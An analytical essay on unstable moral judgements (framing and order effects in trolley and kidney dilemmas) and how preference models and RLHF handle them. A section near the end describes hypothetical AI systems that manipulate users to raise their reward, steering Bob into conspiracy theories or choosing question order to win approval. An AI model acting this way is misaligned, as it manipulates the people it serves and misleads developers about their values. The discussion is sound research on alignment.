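This assumes that the two versions of a question are morally equivalent. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that someone has drunk from it. Similarly, an official who says a programme will save 200 people may be hinting that she recommends it.

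A participant who takes the wording as a hint is reasoning sensibly. The hint is misleading only because the researcher assigned the wording at random, which the participant doesn't know. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics would have to show this case by case, and that any frames that really are equivalent would still reveal unreliable judgements. Researchers could test this explanation by telling participants that a computer had picked the wording at random. If the framing effect then disappeared, inferences about the speaker would be a likely cause.

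Demaree-Cotton similarly points out that when versions of Switch describe the agent as "you" or as John, readers know far more about their own motives and abilities than about John's. Nadelhoffer and Feltz's participants did think that John had more control over the outcome than they would have, with average ratings of 5.12 and 4.28 out of 7. But a larger study found no difference in moral judgements between the two versions, so the change of agent may not affect those judgements.

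In *Frame It Again* (2020), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that it can be rational to value the same outcome differently under two descriptions, even for someone who knows they describe the same thing. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers obeying the goddess Artemis to failing his men, and failing his men to murdering his daughter. Obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act, but each description brings out something that matters about it.

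This defence applies to someone who has both descriptions in mind and feels torn. Participants in most framing experiments see only one description, so they cannot weigh what the other would bring out. When Luptakova, Voorhoeve and Galizzi let participants reconsider pairs of equivalent cases, the participants reduced most of the differences between their ratings, which suggests that they did not see those differences as justified. Agamemnon also has to decide what to do. Even if both of his preferences are rational, killing his daughter cannot be both permissible and impermissible.

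Moral particularism, which the philosopher Jonathan Dancy has argued for since the 1980s, is a different kind of defence. On this view, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If you borrowed a book from someone, that is normally a reason to return it to him, but perhaps not if he stole it from a library. Particularism could explain why fewer people in Andow's experiment on moral relevance agreed that preventing five deaths counts in favour of the act in Push than in Switch.

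However, the situations that matter to a particularist are the circumstances of the act. The circumstances in which a bystander diverts a trolley do not include whether a researcher has just asked about Push. Wording can be morally relevant when the act consists of speaking. For example, a doctor who tells a patient a treatment's death rate rather than its survival rate may affect his decision, and we can judge her for choosing that wording. In the trolley experiments, the wording is only part of the researcher's question.

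The table compares how well the three defences cover the main findings.

| Finding | Choice of words conveys information | Descriptions bring out different reasons | Particularism |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept Switch and reject Push | Not needed | Possibly | Yes |
| Choices differ between lives saved and lives lost | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| People rate Switch lower after Push | Unlikely | Possibly | No |
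| More people would push the man in a foreign language | Unlikely | Possibly | No |
| Two killings change places when people judge them side by side | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| People change their answer to the same dilemma within a week | No | Only if they redescribe it to themselves | No |

*Moral preference reversals* reports the reversal between separate and joint judgements. Seeing the acts together makes it easier to compare how many people each one saves, so participants may be responding to a relevant fact they had overlooked. In that case the joint judgement would be better informed, though this would not make both rankings correct.

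*Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* develops another defence of moral judgements that shift with order, which is that people learn from the earlier case.

Changes of judgement within a week are the hardest to defend, because in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study the dilemmas and their order stayed the same, and reasons did not seem to explain most of the reversals. Nobody recorded how participants described the dilemmas to themselves. A defender of rational framing could say that these descriptions changed the second time, but without a record could say the same about any change in judgement.

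The minimum error these changes imply is also modest. If each dilemma has one right answer, a reversal rate of 14% means that average accuracy over the two sessions can be at most 93%, or somewhat lower if "neither" counts as a wrong answer. The order and wording experiments sometimes imply more error, but only if we reject the defences of those effects.

### Error, or no settled attitude

The accuracy calculations assume there is a right answer. Moral realists, who believe in moral facts, generally accept this, so they think a person who gives incompatible answers to the same question must be wrong at least once. A realist may make an exception for dilemmas so balanced that neither answer is right. This exception doesn't fit most of the weekly reversals very well, since they were large on average, and a person who found the options balanced could have chosen "neither".

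Quasi-realists think moral judgements express attitudes, but that it still makes sense to call them correct or incorrect. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say this sense of "correct" is enough for their argument.

Other anti-realists deny that moral judgements are true or false. In their view, someone who approves of an act on Monday and disapproves of it on Thursday has made no mistake about a moral fact, and may simply have no settled attitude. Demaree-Cotton reports Sinnott-Armstrong's answer that anti-realists can still call a way of forming judgements unacceptable. Even if there are no moral facts, a person might not want her attitude to killing to depend on which question came first.

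On the simplest form of subjectivism, "this is wrong" means "I disapprove of this". Both of her answers could then be true when she gave them, and the limit on accuracy would disappear, because the right answer would change whenever her attitude did.

This view fits poorly with how people treat moral disagreement. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which people saw moral decisions as more binding than other decisions, and saw leaders who abandoned a moral position as hypocrites. People evidently expect moral judgements to last, whereas they allow tastes to change and wouldn't criticise a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next. An anti-realist can accept this evidence without believing in moral facts, because it concerns what people demand of one another.

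Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also suggest that people whose judgements change arbitrarily seem to lack underlying values guiding them. A few reversals are weak evidence of this because, as they note, a person's overall pattern of answers across several dilemmas tends to be quite stable. Someone may therefore care consistently about saving lives and about not killing, without having settled how to weigh the two in a particular case. A moral realist would say that she does not yet know the answer to that case, while an anti-realist would say that she has not yet made up her mind.

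## What a preference model does with shifting judgements

Someone who has not settled how to weigh saving lives against not killing still gives answers, and a preference model turns those answers into a score. Suppose that Nora's judgement of Switch depends on question order in a completely regular way. Her log-odds of approving of diverting the trolley are 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 when Switch comes first and 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 when it comes after Push, so she approves 88% of the time in the first order and 27% in the second. Suppose also that we have so many answers from her, or from people exactly like her, that random error is negligible.

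If half of the answers come from each order, Nora approves in about 57.5% of them. A Bradley-Terry model without any information about order then fits log-odds of ln(57.5/42.5), or about 0.30. An analyst would read this as a weak preference for diverting the trolley, although Nora has a clear leaning every time she answers. Ruth, who is simply unsure about Switch, gets the same score:

| | Switch first | Push first | Both orders equally | Fitted log-odds |
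|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 88% | 27% | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| Ruth | 57.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0.30 |

The more order shifts Nora's judgements, the more indifferent she looks in the fitted model. If order shifted her log-odds by 4 in either direction instead of 1.5, she would approve 99% of the time in one order and 3% in the other, but the fitted log-odds would be only 0.04, or about a 51% chance of approval.

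Now suppose the developer always shows Switch first. The model fits log-odds of 2, and Nora appears to approve strongly. If Push always comes first, it fits −1, and she appears to disapprove. Neither data set contains any sign of a problem. If the developer held back some answers to test the model, it would predict them well, because they were collected using the same order.

Asking Nora again also helps less than one might expect. If the order is random each time, two of her answers disagree 49% of the time, as often as two of Ruth's. If the order stays the same, Nora's answers disagree only 30% of the time on average, while Ruth's still disagree 49% of the time.

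### Statistical remedies

Analysts have many ways to extend the basic model or improve the data, and each suits a different kind of instability.

| Remedy | Pattern it can represent | Result for Nora |
|---|---|---|
| More answers | Random variation | 0.30, with a smaller margin of error |
| Random order | An influence that the developer can vary | 0.30 instead of 2 or −1 |
| A term for order | A regular shift with a recorded cause | 0.5, plus or minus 1.5 |
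| A noise level for each person | Some people answering more randomly than others | The same approval rate in both orders |
| A mixture of rankings | Switching between a few coherent outlooks | 2 and −1, if the data show which answers came from the same session |
| More weight on recent answers | A lasting change of mind | About 0.30, with a larger margin of error |
| Scores that change over time | Gradual change | About 0.30 throughout, if the order is random |
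| An "undecided" option | Uncertainty that people recognise in themselves | Little change, since she seldom feels unsure |

More data would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't make it describe Nora any better. The 95% confidence interval for her approval rate is about 48% to 67% with 100 answers in random order, and 56.5% to 58.5% with 10,000. Randomizing the order keeps the developer's arbitrary choice of order from deciding the result, but the analyst still has to assume that an average over the two orders is worth knowing.

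A term for order gives a much better description:

ln[P(approve)/P(disapprove)] = a + bx

Here x is 1 when Switch comes first and −1 when Push does. The best fit, a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, reproduces both approval rates. But the analyst can include order only if they have thought of it as a possible influence and have a record of it. The order term must also differ between questions, since order moves judgements of Switch more than judgements of Push. If ten yes-or-no influences can combine in any way, there are 1,024 contexts to estimate. And to predict a judgement free of order effects, the analyst would have to set x to 0, but Nora always answers one question before the other, so x is never 0.

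### Noise that varies

Another extension multiplies the difference between two scores by a number, β, that is lower for people who answer more randomly. It can represent a group in which some annotators are careless, but not Nora. Even if β changes from one occasion to the next, it is never negative, so lowering it moves her log-odds towards zero but can't turn approval into disapproval.

A single question is also not enough to determine β, because a score gap of 2 with β at 0.15 gives the same log-odds as a gap of 0.3 with β at 1. One way around this is to assume that everyone has the same scores and compare how closely each person's answers follow them. That assumption is hard to defend when people disagree about morality.

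Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary from answer to answer. An AI judge estimates the probability that the response an annotator chose reflects a cognitive bias, and the method lowers β as that probability rises. An answer with a β of zero has no influence on the scores. They trained models on problems designed to trigger biases, with labels that favoured the biased response three times out of four, and report that the adjustment made the models more likely to prefer unbiased responses.

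Each of those problems has an option that the researchers could treat as unbiased. In one, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Switch has no answer that can be treated as unbiased in this way. If the judge considers rejecting Switch after Push biased, and the method ignores those answers, Nora's approval rate rises from 57.5% to 91%. If the judge instead considers accepting Switch before seeing Push biased, her approval rate falls to 24%.

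Noise that differs between comparisons can even reverse a ranking. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers people who notice some differences between options more easily than others. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because C's faults are easiest to notice beside B. Most people choose the better option in every pair, but if each pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their total wins and puts B first. B wins an average of 1.28 times per round of three comparisons, while A wins 1.20 times.

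Xing looked for this kind of misfit in about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two language models. The win rates departed from the best-fitting scores by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008). The departure was small, and it was no longer significant when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The votes combine many people and prompts, so uneven attention is only one possible cause.

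### Several rankings, or one that changes

A mixture model assumes that a person switches between a few complete rankings. Nora may have one outlook in which saving lives matters most and another in which not killing matters most. An analyst cannot detect this from her answers to Switch alone. Suppose she also answers a similar question, with the same log-odds, in the same session. Both answers then come from the same outlook, and they agree 70% of the time. Ruth's two answers agree only 51% of the time. An analyst can use this difference only if the data set records which answers came from the same session.

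Observing more kinds of choice can also help. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models a person whose deliberate ranking and automatic responses jointly influence every choice. Under its assumptions, an analyst cannot isolate the deliberate ranking from choices between two options alone, but can do so by observing how adding a third option changes the relative odds of choosing the other two.

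Other methods assume that a person's scores change over time. Keswani and colleagues mention some that give more weight to the latest choices and others that update an AI system's objective as it learns more. These methods suit people whose views have changed. For people with steady views, giving recent answers extra weight mostly wastes data. If an answer's weight halves with every ten newer answers, the data are never worth more than about 29 equally weighted answers, however many the person gives.

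These methods can also misclassify an order effect as a change of mind. If a study puts Switch first in its early sessions and Push first in its later ones, Nora will appear to have turned against diverting the trolley. Keswani and colleagues recommend giving recent answers more weight when a preference has legitimately changed, and using noise-resistant methods when the changes are random. A developer therefore needs to know why someone's answers changed before choosing between the two.

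### Letting people say that they are undecided

None of these models lets a person decline to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people can decline. In a pilot study with 15 questions, 60 participants had to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, while another 62 could flip a coin instead. For each question, the researchers identified the patient who received more votes.

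| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

When participants had to choose, the more popular patient won 83% of the votes. In the group that could also flip a coin, that patient's share was 89% without the coin flips, and 77% with each flip counted as half a vote for each patient. To match the 83%, about 71% of the coin flips would have to go to the more popular patient. This suggests that many people who would rather flip a coin lean one way when they have to choose.

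McElfresh and colleagues' pilot suggests that undecided people don't choose at random when forced to choose, although the statistical test treated the same person's 15 answers as independent. They take this to disprove the common assumption that people are undecided only when two options are nearly equivalent. But a person can lean slightly towards one of two nearly equivalent options, so non-random choices don't rule out the assumption. In the researchers' own example, two patients differ only in having three or four drinks a week. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when it was allowed.

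In a larger study, the researchers compared several rules for when people choose the coin. They fitted each rule to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on another 20. Among the 106 participants who used the coin at least once, the rule that people choose it when the patients are too similar fitted best for 29, and the rule that they choose it when both patients are attractive candidates fitted best for 22. A standard logit model fitted best for only five. A neural network fitted best for 30, but it does not explain the indecision. Each person gave too few answers to establish which rule they were using, but the counts suggest that indecision has more than one cause.

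The researchers also report that two of their rules predicted forced choices better than the standard logit model. This may have nothing to do with indecision, because the two rules fitted forced choices equally well even though one assumes that people are undecided when patients are similar and the other when they are very different. Both rules set the log-odds to twice the difference between the patients' scores, while the standard model normally uses the difference itself. Since the researchers limited the size of the weights, the two rules could probably fit more decisive choices than the standard model.

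An undecided option would help separate Ruth, who could say she was unsure, from Nora, who would seldom want to. It would also identify some non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. Developers who replace annotators with language models would benefit less because, according to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), such models rarely express indecision, however the option is worded.

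### The same answers from different values

Suppose the developer has recorded everything about the order and knows that Nora's log-odds are 2 and −1. What does she value? At least four accounts fit equally well:

| Account | Her value, as log-odds | Bias when Switch comes first | Bias after Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two orders mislead her equally | 0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Only Push misleads her | 2 | 0 | −3 |
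| She judges well only after considering Push | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| Order matters to her, so neither answer is biased | 2 before Push, −1 after it | 0 | 0 |

This is an identification problem, which means that different accounts predict exactly the same data, so no amount of that data can show which is correct. Xing proves a general version for choices between pairs of options. Any scores, combined with any levels of attention, can be made to fit the observed choices perfectly by adding some set of other influences, such as order or salience. A larger neural network or a Bayesian prior cannot fix this without further assumptions about which influences are possible.

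Economists face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that more than one combination of values, beliefs and patience can account for the same choices. Sometimes the analyst can assume a person's values, for example that a player wants to win the game, and work out their beliefs. The analyst can't do this with moral judgements, because the values are what they are trying to find. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that RLHF can produce useful systems even though the comparisons only partly determine the reward.

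Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a broader result. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This is true even if an observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so further observation cannot reveal which reward function is hers.

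To see why, suppose that Nora always accepts Switch when it comes first and always rejects it after Push. These accounts all predict her behaviour:

- She values nothing, and her planner is a fixed habit of giving these answers.
- She values giving exactly these answers in exactly these orders, and is perfectly rational.
- She values giving the opposite answers, and always does what she values least.

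Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot rule out these far-fetched accounts by choosing the simplest theory that fits, as a scientist normally would. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce Nora's behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The three strange accounts add only a short instruction to that description, such as "value nothing".

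A sensible account of a person needs much more, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her in each situation. For example, in one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, an irrelevant number affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity therefore favours the strange accounts. It also can't distinguish a sensible account from its mirror image, which reverses both the values and the planner, because the reversal adds only a few characters.

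The formal results show that the strange accounts are among the simplest, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that every sensible account is more complex is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The mirror-image problem does not depend on that conjecture, and it is serious on its own, because an AI system that got a person's values backwards would pursue what she most wanted to avoid.

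Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call fits both aims, even though they are opposites. We could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting that would still require assumptions about how she makes decisions.

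In practice, people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share what they call normative assumptions about what someone might plausibly value and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model includes one, that people choose the option they value more at least half the time, which rules out the mirror image. For Nora, assuming that the two orders mislead her equally gives a value of 0.5. Asking her which order misled her might not settle the matter, because people's assessments of their own values can also depend on question order.

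### Experiments and knowledge of the bias

A developer can rule out some explanations by changing a person's situation instead of just watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who repeatedly tries several options while an AI system observes only her choices. Suppose she mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 40% of the time then seems to her to work 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). She behaves exactly like an unbiased person with an option that really works 70% of the time, and the paper proves that the AI system can never tell the two people apart by watching.

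If the AI system makes one option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person eventually gives up on it, but a person with a strong confirmation bias, who is already confident in the option and discounts bad news, keeps choosing it. This test can miss biases that do not depend on what a person believes. For instance, someone who overlooks some successes but notices every failure sees a run of failures just as an unbiased person does.

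Randomising the order of questions is a milder intervention of the same kind. It shows that order shifts Nora's log-odds by 3, which cannot be learned from answers collected in a single order. It does not rule out any of the four accounts of her values, because they all predict that shift.

Even biased answers become useful if the analyst has good reason to accept one account of the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known values and biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. An observer who treated these biases as random noise sometimes inferred the simulated people's values less accurately than one who ignored their behaviour and kept the initial guess. An observer who knew the kind of bias, but not its exact strength, did better than one who treated it as noise.

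The simulated people's values were sometimes easier to infer from biased behaviour than from fully rational behaviour. To see how this could happen with moral judgements, suppose two people approve of an act with log-odds of 3 and 5. They say yes 95% and 99% of the time, so it takes many answers to tell them apart. If the analyst knows that a certain earlier question lowers everyone's log-odds by 4, asking it first brings their approval rates to 27% and 73%.

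This depends on knowing the bias, which Chan and colleagues knew only because they had programmed it. They used simulations partly because nobody can check an inference against a real person's true reward function. Their result is a good reason to study biases and include them in models, but it doesn't solve the identification problem.

Response times could provide some of the missing evidence. Xing analysed about 32,000 trials in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore contained information about the size of the difference, which a single choice hardly revealed. If moral judgements work similarly, Nora should answer faster than Ruth in both orders. But this extrapolates a long way from judging angles, and some people are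 slower than others whatever the question.

### Are richer noise models enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that AI developers already have the tools they need. Developers could add a noise level for each annotator, an effect for each item and whatever other terms the data require, without asking whether annotators' answers are real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the inconsistencies, but reply that different kinds of answer need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information about values, so they would exclude it or give it less weight. A constructed preference contains information that holds while the framing stays the same, so they would improve the question and interpret the answer with caution.

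The difference matters if we add Iris, who has no view about Switch and takes her cue from the previous question, but happens to approve as often as Nora does in each order. A model with a term for order fits both women's answers perfectly, with the same parameter values. That is enough for a developer who only wants to predict their answers. But on Ghafouri and colleagues' approach, a developer who wants to learn their values should treat Nora's answers as weak evidence and discard Iris's, and the developer can't tell from the model which woman is which.

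This supports Ghafouri and colleagues, but the consistency checks they recommend would not distinguish Nora from Iris on this question either. Developers would need other evidence, such as whether each woman's answers fit her views on related questions or predict what she does. Ghafouri and colleagues list both as signs of a real preference.

Two annotators can each be entirely consistent and still disagree because they interpret the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A noise model with separate scores for each annotator would represent them as having different preferences. If they agree about which response is more informative and which is more supportive, the developer should rewrite the instructions, not train a separate model for each annotator.

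Defenders of noise models can reply that non-attitudes often do little harm. Suppose 30% of annotators have no view, and of the rest, 55% prefer response B and 45% prefer response A. If those without a view choose at random, A gets 46.5% of the votes, so B still wins. If they always pick whichever response comes first, and A always comes first, A wins with 61.5%. Randomising the order of the responses brings A back to 46.5%, without anyone working out who holds a view.

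That reply works when developers can vary the influence freely and care only about which option wins. It works less well for the wording of a moral question, because there is no complete list of equivalent wordings to draw from at random, and people can disagree about whether two wordings are equivalent.

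## Which judgements a model of human values should learn from

Even if a model represented every context perfectly, its developers would still have to decide which judgements an AI system should act on. For Nora, the model would correctly predict that she usually approves of diverting the trolley when Switch comes first and usually disapproves when it comes after Push. The developers would have to choose between those answers. Keswani and colleagues raise the same question about people whose choices between kidney patients change over time. Should an AI system follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two, or neither?

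The main proposals differ over what to collect from people, and over who resolves the conflict when the answers disagree.

### Judgements made under good conditions

The philosopher John Rawls thought that moral theory should start from a selection of people's judgements. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he sets aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He calls the rest considered judgements. In a 1951 article, he had also required judgements to be stable, meaning that competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases at other times.

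Developers could apply much of this by asking annotators how sure they are, repeating some questions, and discarding answers that are hesitant or that change. But these filters would mostly remove answers to the hardest questions, such as the kidney choices that divided opinion. A model trained only on the stable answers would have little evidence about how people weigh, say, one patient's children against another's long wait.

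The filters would also miss order effects. Someone can be calm, disinterested and confident, and still judge Switch more harshly because she has just read about Push.

For Rawls, selecting judgements is only the first step towards reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and judgements fit together. Suppose a woman is inclined to accept these three claims:

- It is permissible to divert the trolley in Switch.
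- It is wrong to push the man in Push.
- There is no morally important difference between the two cases.

They can't all be true, so she has to give one up. If she decides there is a difference after all, she can adopt the Doctrine of the Double Effect. If she drops her objection to pushing, she moves towards utilitarianism. If she withdraws her approval of diverting, she may conclude that it is always wrong to kill one person to save five. Each revision makes her views consistent, so she can't choose between them on consistency alone. She will presumably keep the claims she holds most firmly, and these may depend on which case she considered first. Rawls asked whether there is only one reflective equilibrium, and left the question open.

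How much the starting point matters in practice is uncertain. The order in which people consider cases changes their judgements about them, and reflection starts from those judgements, but there is much less evidence that order changes people's principles. A direct test would start people from different cases, give them weeks to reflect, and compare the views they reach.

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this idea for AI, called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act on these wishes only where they converge. Because the system would predict people's reflection rather than ask them to do it, it would also have to predict which arguments they would meet first. If one sequence of arguments would lead Nora to accept diverting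 the trolley and another would lead her to reject it, there is no single prediction to act on. Acting only where wishes converge avoids an arbitrary choice, but could leave the system with no guidance on the questions that divide people most.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that anyone knows how to put such an abstract principle into practice. They discuss the more modest aim of satisfying the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. Someone who learns how long patients usually survive on dialysis may decide that a long wait matters more than she had thought, and her later preference is then the better guide. But people's values also change in ways that have little to do with information. If she has a child and then cares more about patients with children, more facts about kidneys will not settle whether her new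 priority is wiser than the old one.

### Letting people revise their own answers

Developers could instead have people do the reflecting, by showing them related cases together and letting them change their answers, and then train the model on the revised answers. The experiment by Luptakova, Voorhoeve and Galizzi gives this approach some support, because participants who reconsidered pairs of equivalent cases reduced most of the differences between their ratings.

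Keswani and colleagues suggest two ways to treat people whose kidney choices vary and who seem to weigh many features each time. If their preferences are still forming, researchers could show them more cases and train the AI system on their later answers. If they prefer to think through each case afresh, the system could follow their current preferences, and researchers would show them where their answers to repeated pairs conflict. But a person's choices alone do not show which group they belong to.

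When people revise their own answers, they decide the final verdict, but the developer still chooses which cases they see together. Diverting the trolley may look like another way of killing an innocent man when it is shown beside Push. It may instead look like a sensible way to limit the damage if the other case is a pilot steering a failing plane away from a city and towards a single farmhouse. Revised answers could depend on the choice of cases much as first answers depend on order.

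### Asking for reasons

People who make the same choice may have different reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked twenty people why time on the kidney waiting list should count. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some thought of the years a patient had suffered on dialysis, and others believed it was fair to help whoever had waited longest. These people might agree about most pairs of patients but disagree about someone who joined the list last week and has a year to live. A developer who knows their reasons can anticipate the disagreement without testing that case.

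Giving reasons can also change a judgement. Four of the twenty interviewees changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature of the patients should count. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. The researchers think such discussion could be useful when collecting moral judgements if it brings people closer to their final view. In the later study of repeated choices, Keswani and colleagues call for data on people's reasons as well.

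In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had already designed a method that collects values instead of choices. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion for choosing that matters to someone for more than practical reasons. If you are picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, the need for it to be open is only practical, but wanting a place where you can talk intimately reflects something you value.

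In their method, a chatbot interviews people about what an AI model should consider when it answers a particular request. One request comes from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Each value goes on a card that describes it in concrete terms. Participants then compare two cards and say which value is wiser in that context. The results form a moral graph, which records which values people consider wiser than others in each context. A model would follow the values that people consider wisest.

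This can reduce conflict, because people who disagree about a policy may have compatible values. "Pro-choice" and "follow the word of the religious leader" lead to different advice for the girl. But a single reply could both encourage her to make her own choice, as one card describes, and help her find people with more life experience, as another describes.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive requests. They report that 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had themselves sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these women as experts. The researchers left training a model on the graph to future work.

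High approval shows that people accept the procedure, but not that they would give the same answers next week. Participants also said they had a better idea of what mattered to them afterwards, which Klingefjord and colleagues count in the method's favour. But people may equally have partly constructed their values during the interview, in which case a chatbot that asked different questions might have produced different cards. Choosing the wiser of two values is also a comparison, so order and wording could affect it as they affect other comparisons. Repeating the interviews with new wording would show how much the answers depend on it.

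People can also be mistaken about their reasons. In the choice-blindness experiments, some participants defended answers they had never given. A stated reason is still useful evidence about how to interpret a choice, but a developer should check it against the person's other choices.

### Agreed standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether an AI system should aim to satisfy individual preferences at all. When annotators choose the more helpful of two responses, they are usually judging how well each response meets a standard, not saying which one they would want for themselves. On this view, RLHF already teaches AI systems the standards for a role, although developers describe it as learning what people prefer.

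Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would make these standards explicit and have everyone with a stake in a system negotiate them. The standards would vary with the system's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant, they suggest, does not presume to know what a person prefers, and helps her think through a hard choice instead of making it for her. It also lets her values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others on her behalf. People's judgements would still help show what the standards should be, but they would not all have to count equally. For example, developers could give more weight to the people a particular harm affects most.

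An explicit standard should prevent some apparent disagreements, such as when annotators interpret "helpful" differently. It also gives people a fixed text to appeal to when their impressions of a case shift. But the people who negotiate the standard are as open to influence as anyone else, since answers to general moral questionnaires changed about as often as answers to dilemmas. Someone must also apply the standard, and in the PluriHarms data set people sometimes gave very different harm scores to similar requests.

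People may also not agree on norms for a system to follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on, and that each group can have its own system if it hardly affects outsiders. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when one group's system seriously harms others.

Developers had already experimented with public input in 2023, when Collective Constitutional AI asked people to propose principles for a language model and vote on them. Klingefjord and colleagues object that some of the results, such as "The AI should be fun", are too vague to guide a model's behaviour. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also supports the idea of role-based standards. It argues that the documents governing a model should state and justify the standards for its role, and that these standards should come from fair deliberation among stakeholders.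 This is a proposal about governance and doesn't show that such deliberation produces stable standards.

### When the AI system can change the person

All these approaches become harder to apply if an AI system can influence the judgements it learns from. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

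Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases where an AI system can permanently change what a person wants. A system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if it would leave her more satisfied, on average over the long run, than she could be otherwise.

The order of questions could serve the same purpose. Suppose an AI system recommends diverting the trolley and receives a reward whenever Nora approves. If it can choose what to ask her first, it will learn by trial and error to avoid mentioning Push. Its developer might then take her approval as evidence that the recommendation matches her values.

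Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count when a person's preferences change.

| Evaluation that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores her earlier objections to being influenced |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in her early views |
| The one she would have had without the system | Rules out helping her improve on that |
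| Hers at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Hers at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Limits what the system can do, and can still reward clickbait |
| One that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every one she could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | May leave inaction as the only option |

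Extrapolated volition belongs in the second-to-last row. A system that relies on a person's initial evaluation can still have reason to change her. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him one.

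These invented examples show that each option can fail, but not how often. The best comparable data on change over time come from the kidney study, where models of the people whose judgements were least stable became only slightly less accurate over about a week. Changes could be larger over the years that someone might use an AI assistant.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that standard training methods still rely on a fixed snapshot of preferences. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining on fresh answers may not be enough to fix this. In their example, once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants more conspiracy theories.

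### When an average is good enough

Most developers instead collect one answer per question, from people in whatever context they happen to be in, and fit a model to all the answers. For many questions that is reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues criticise current practice but accept it where annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons where one response is clearly better plausibly meet these conditions.

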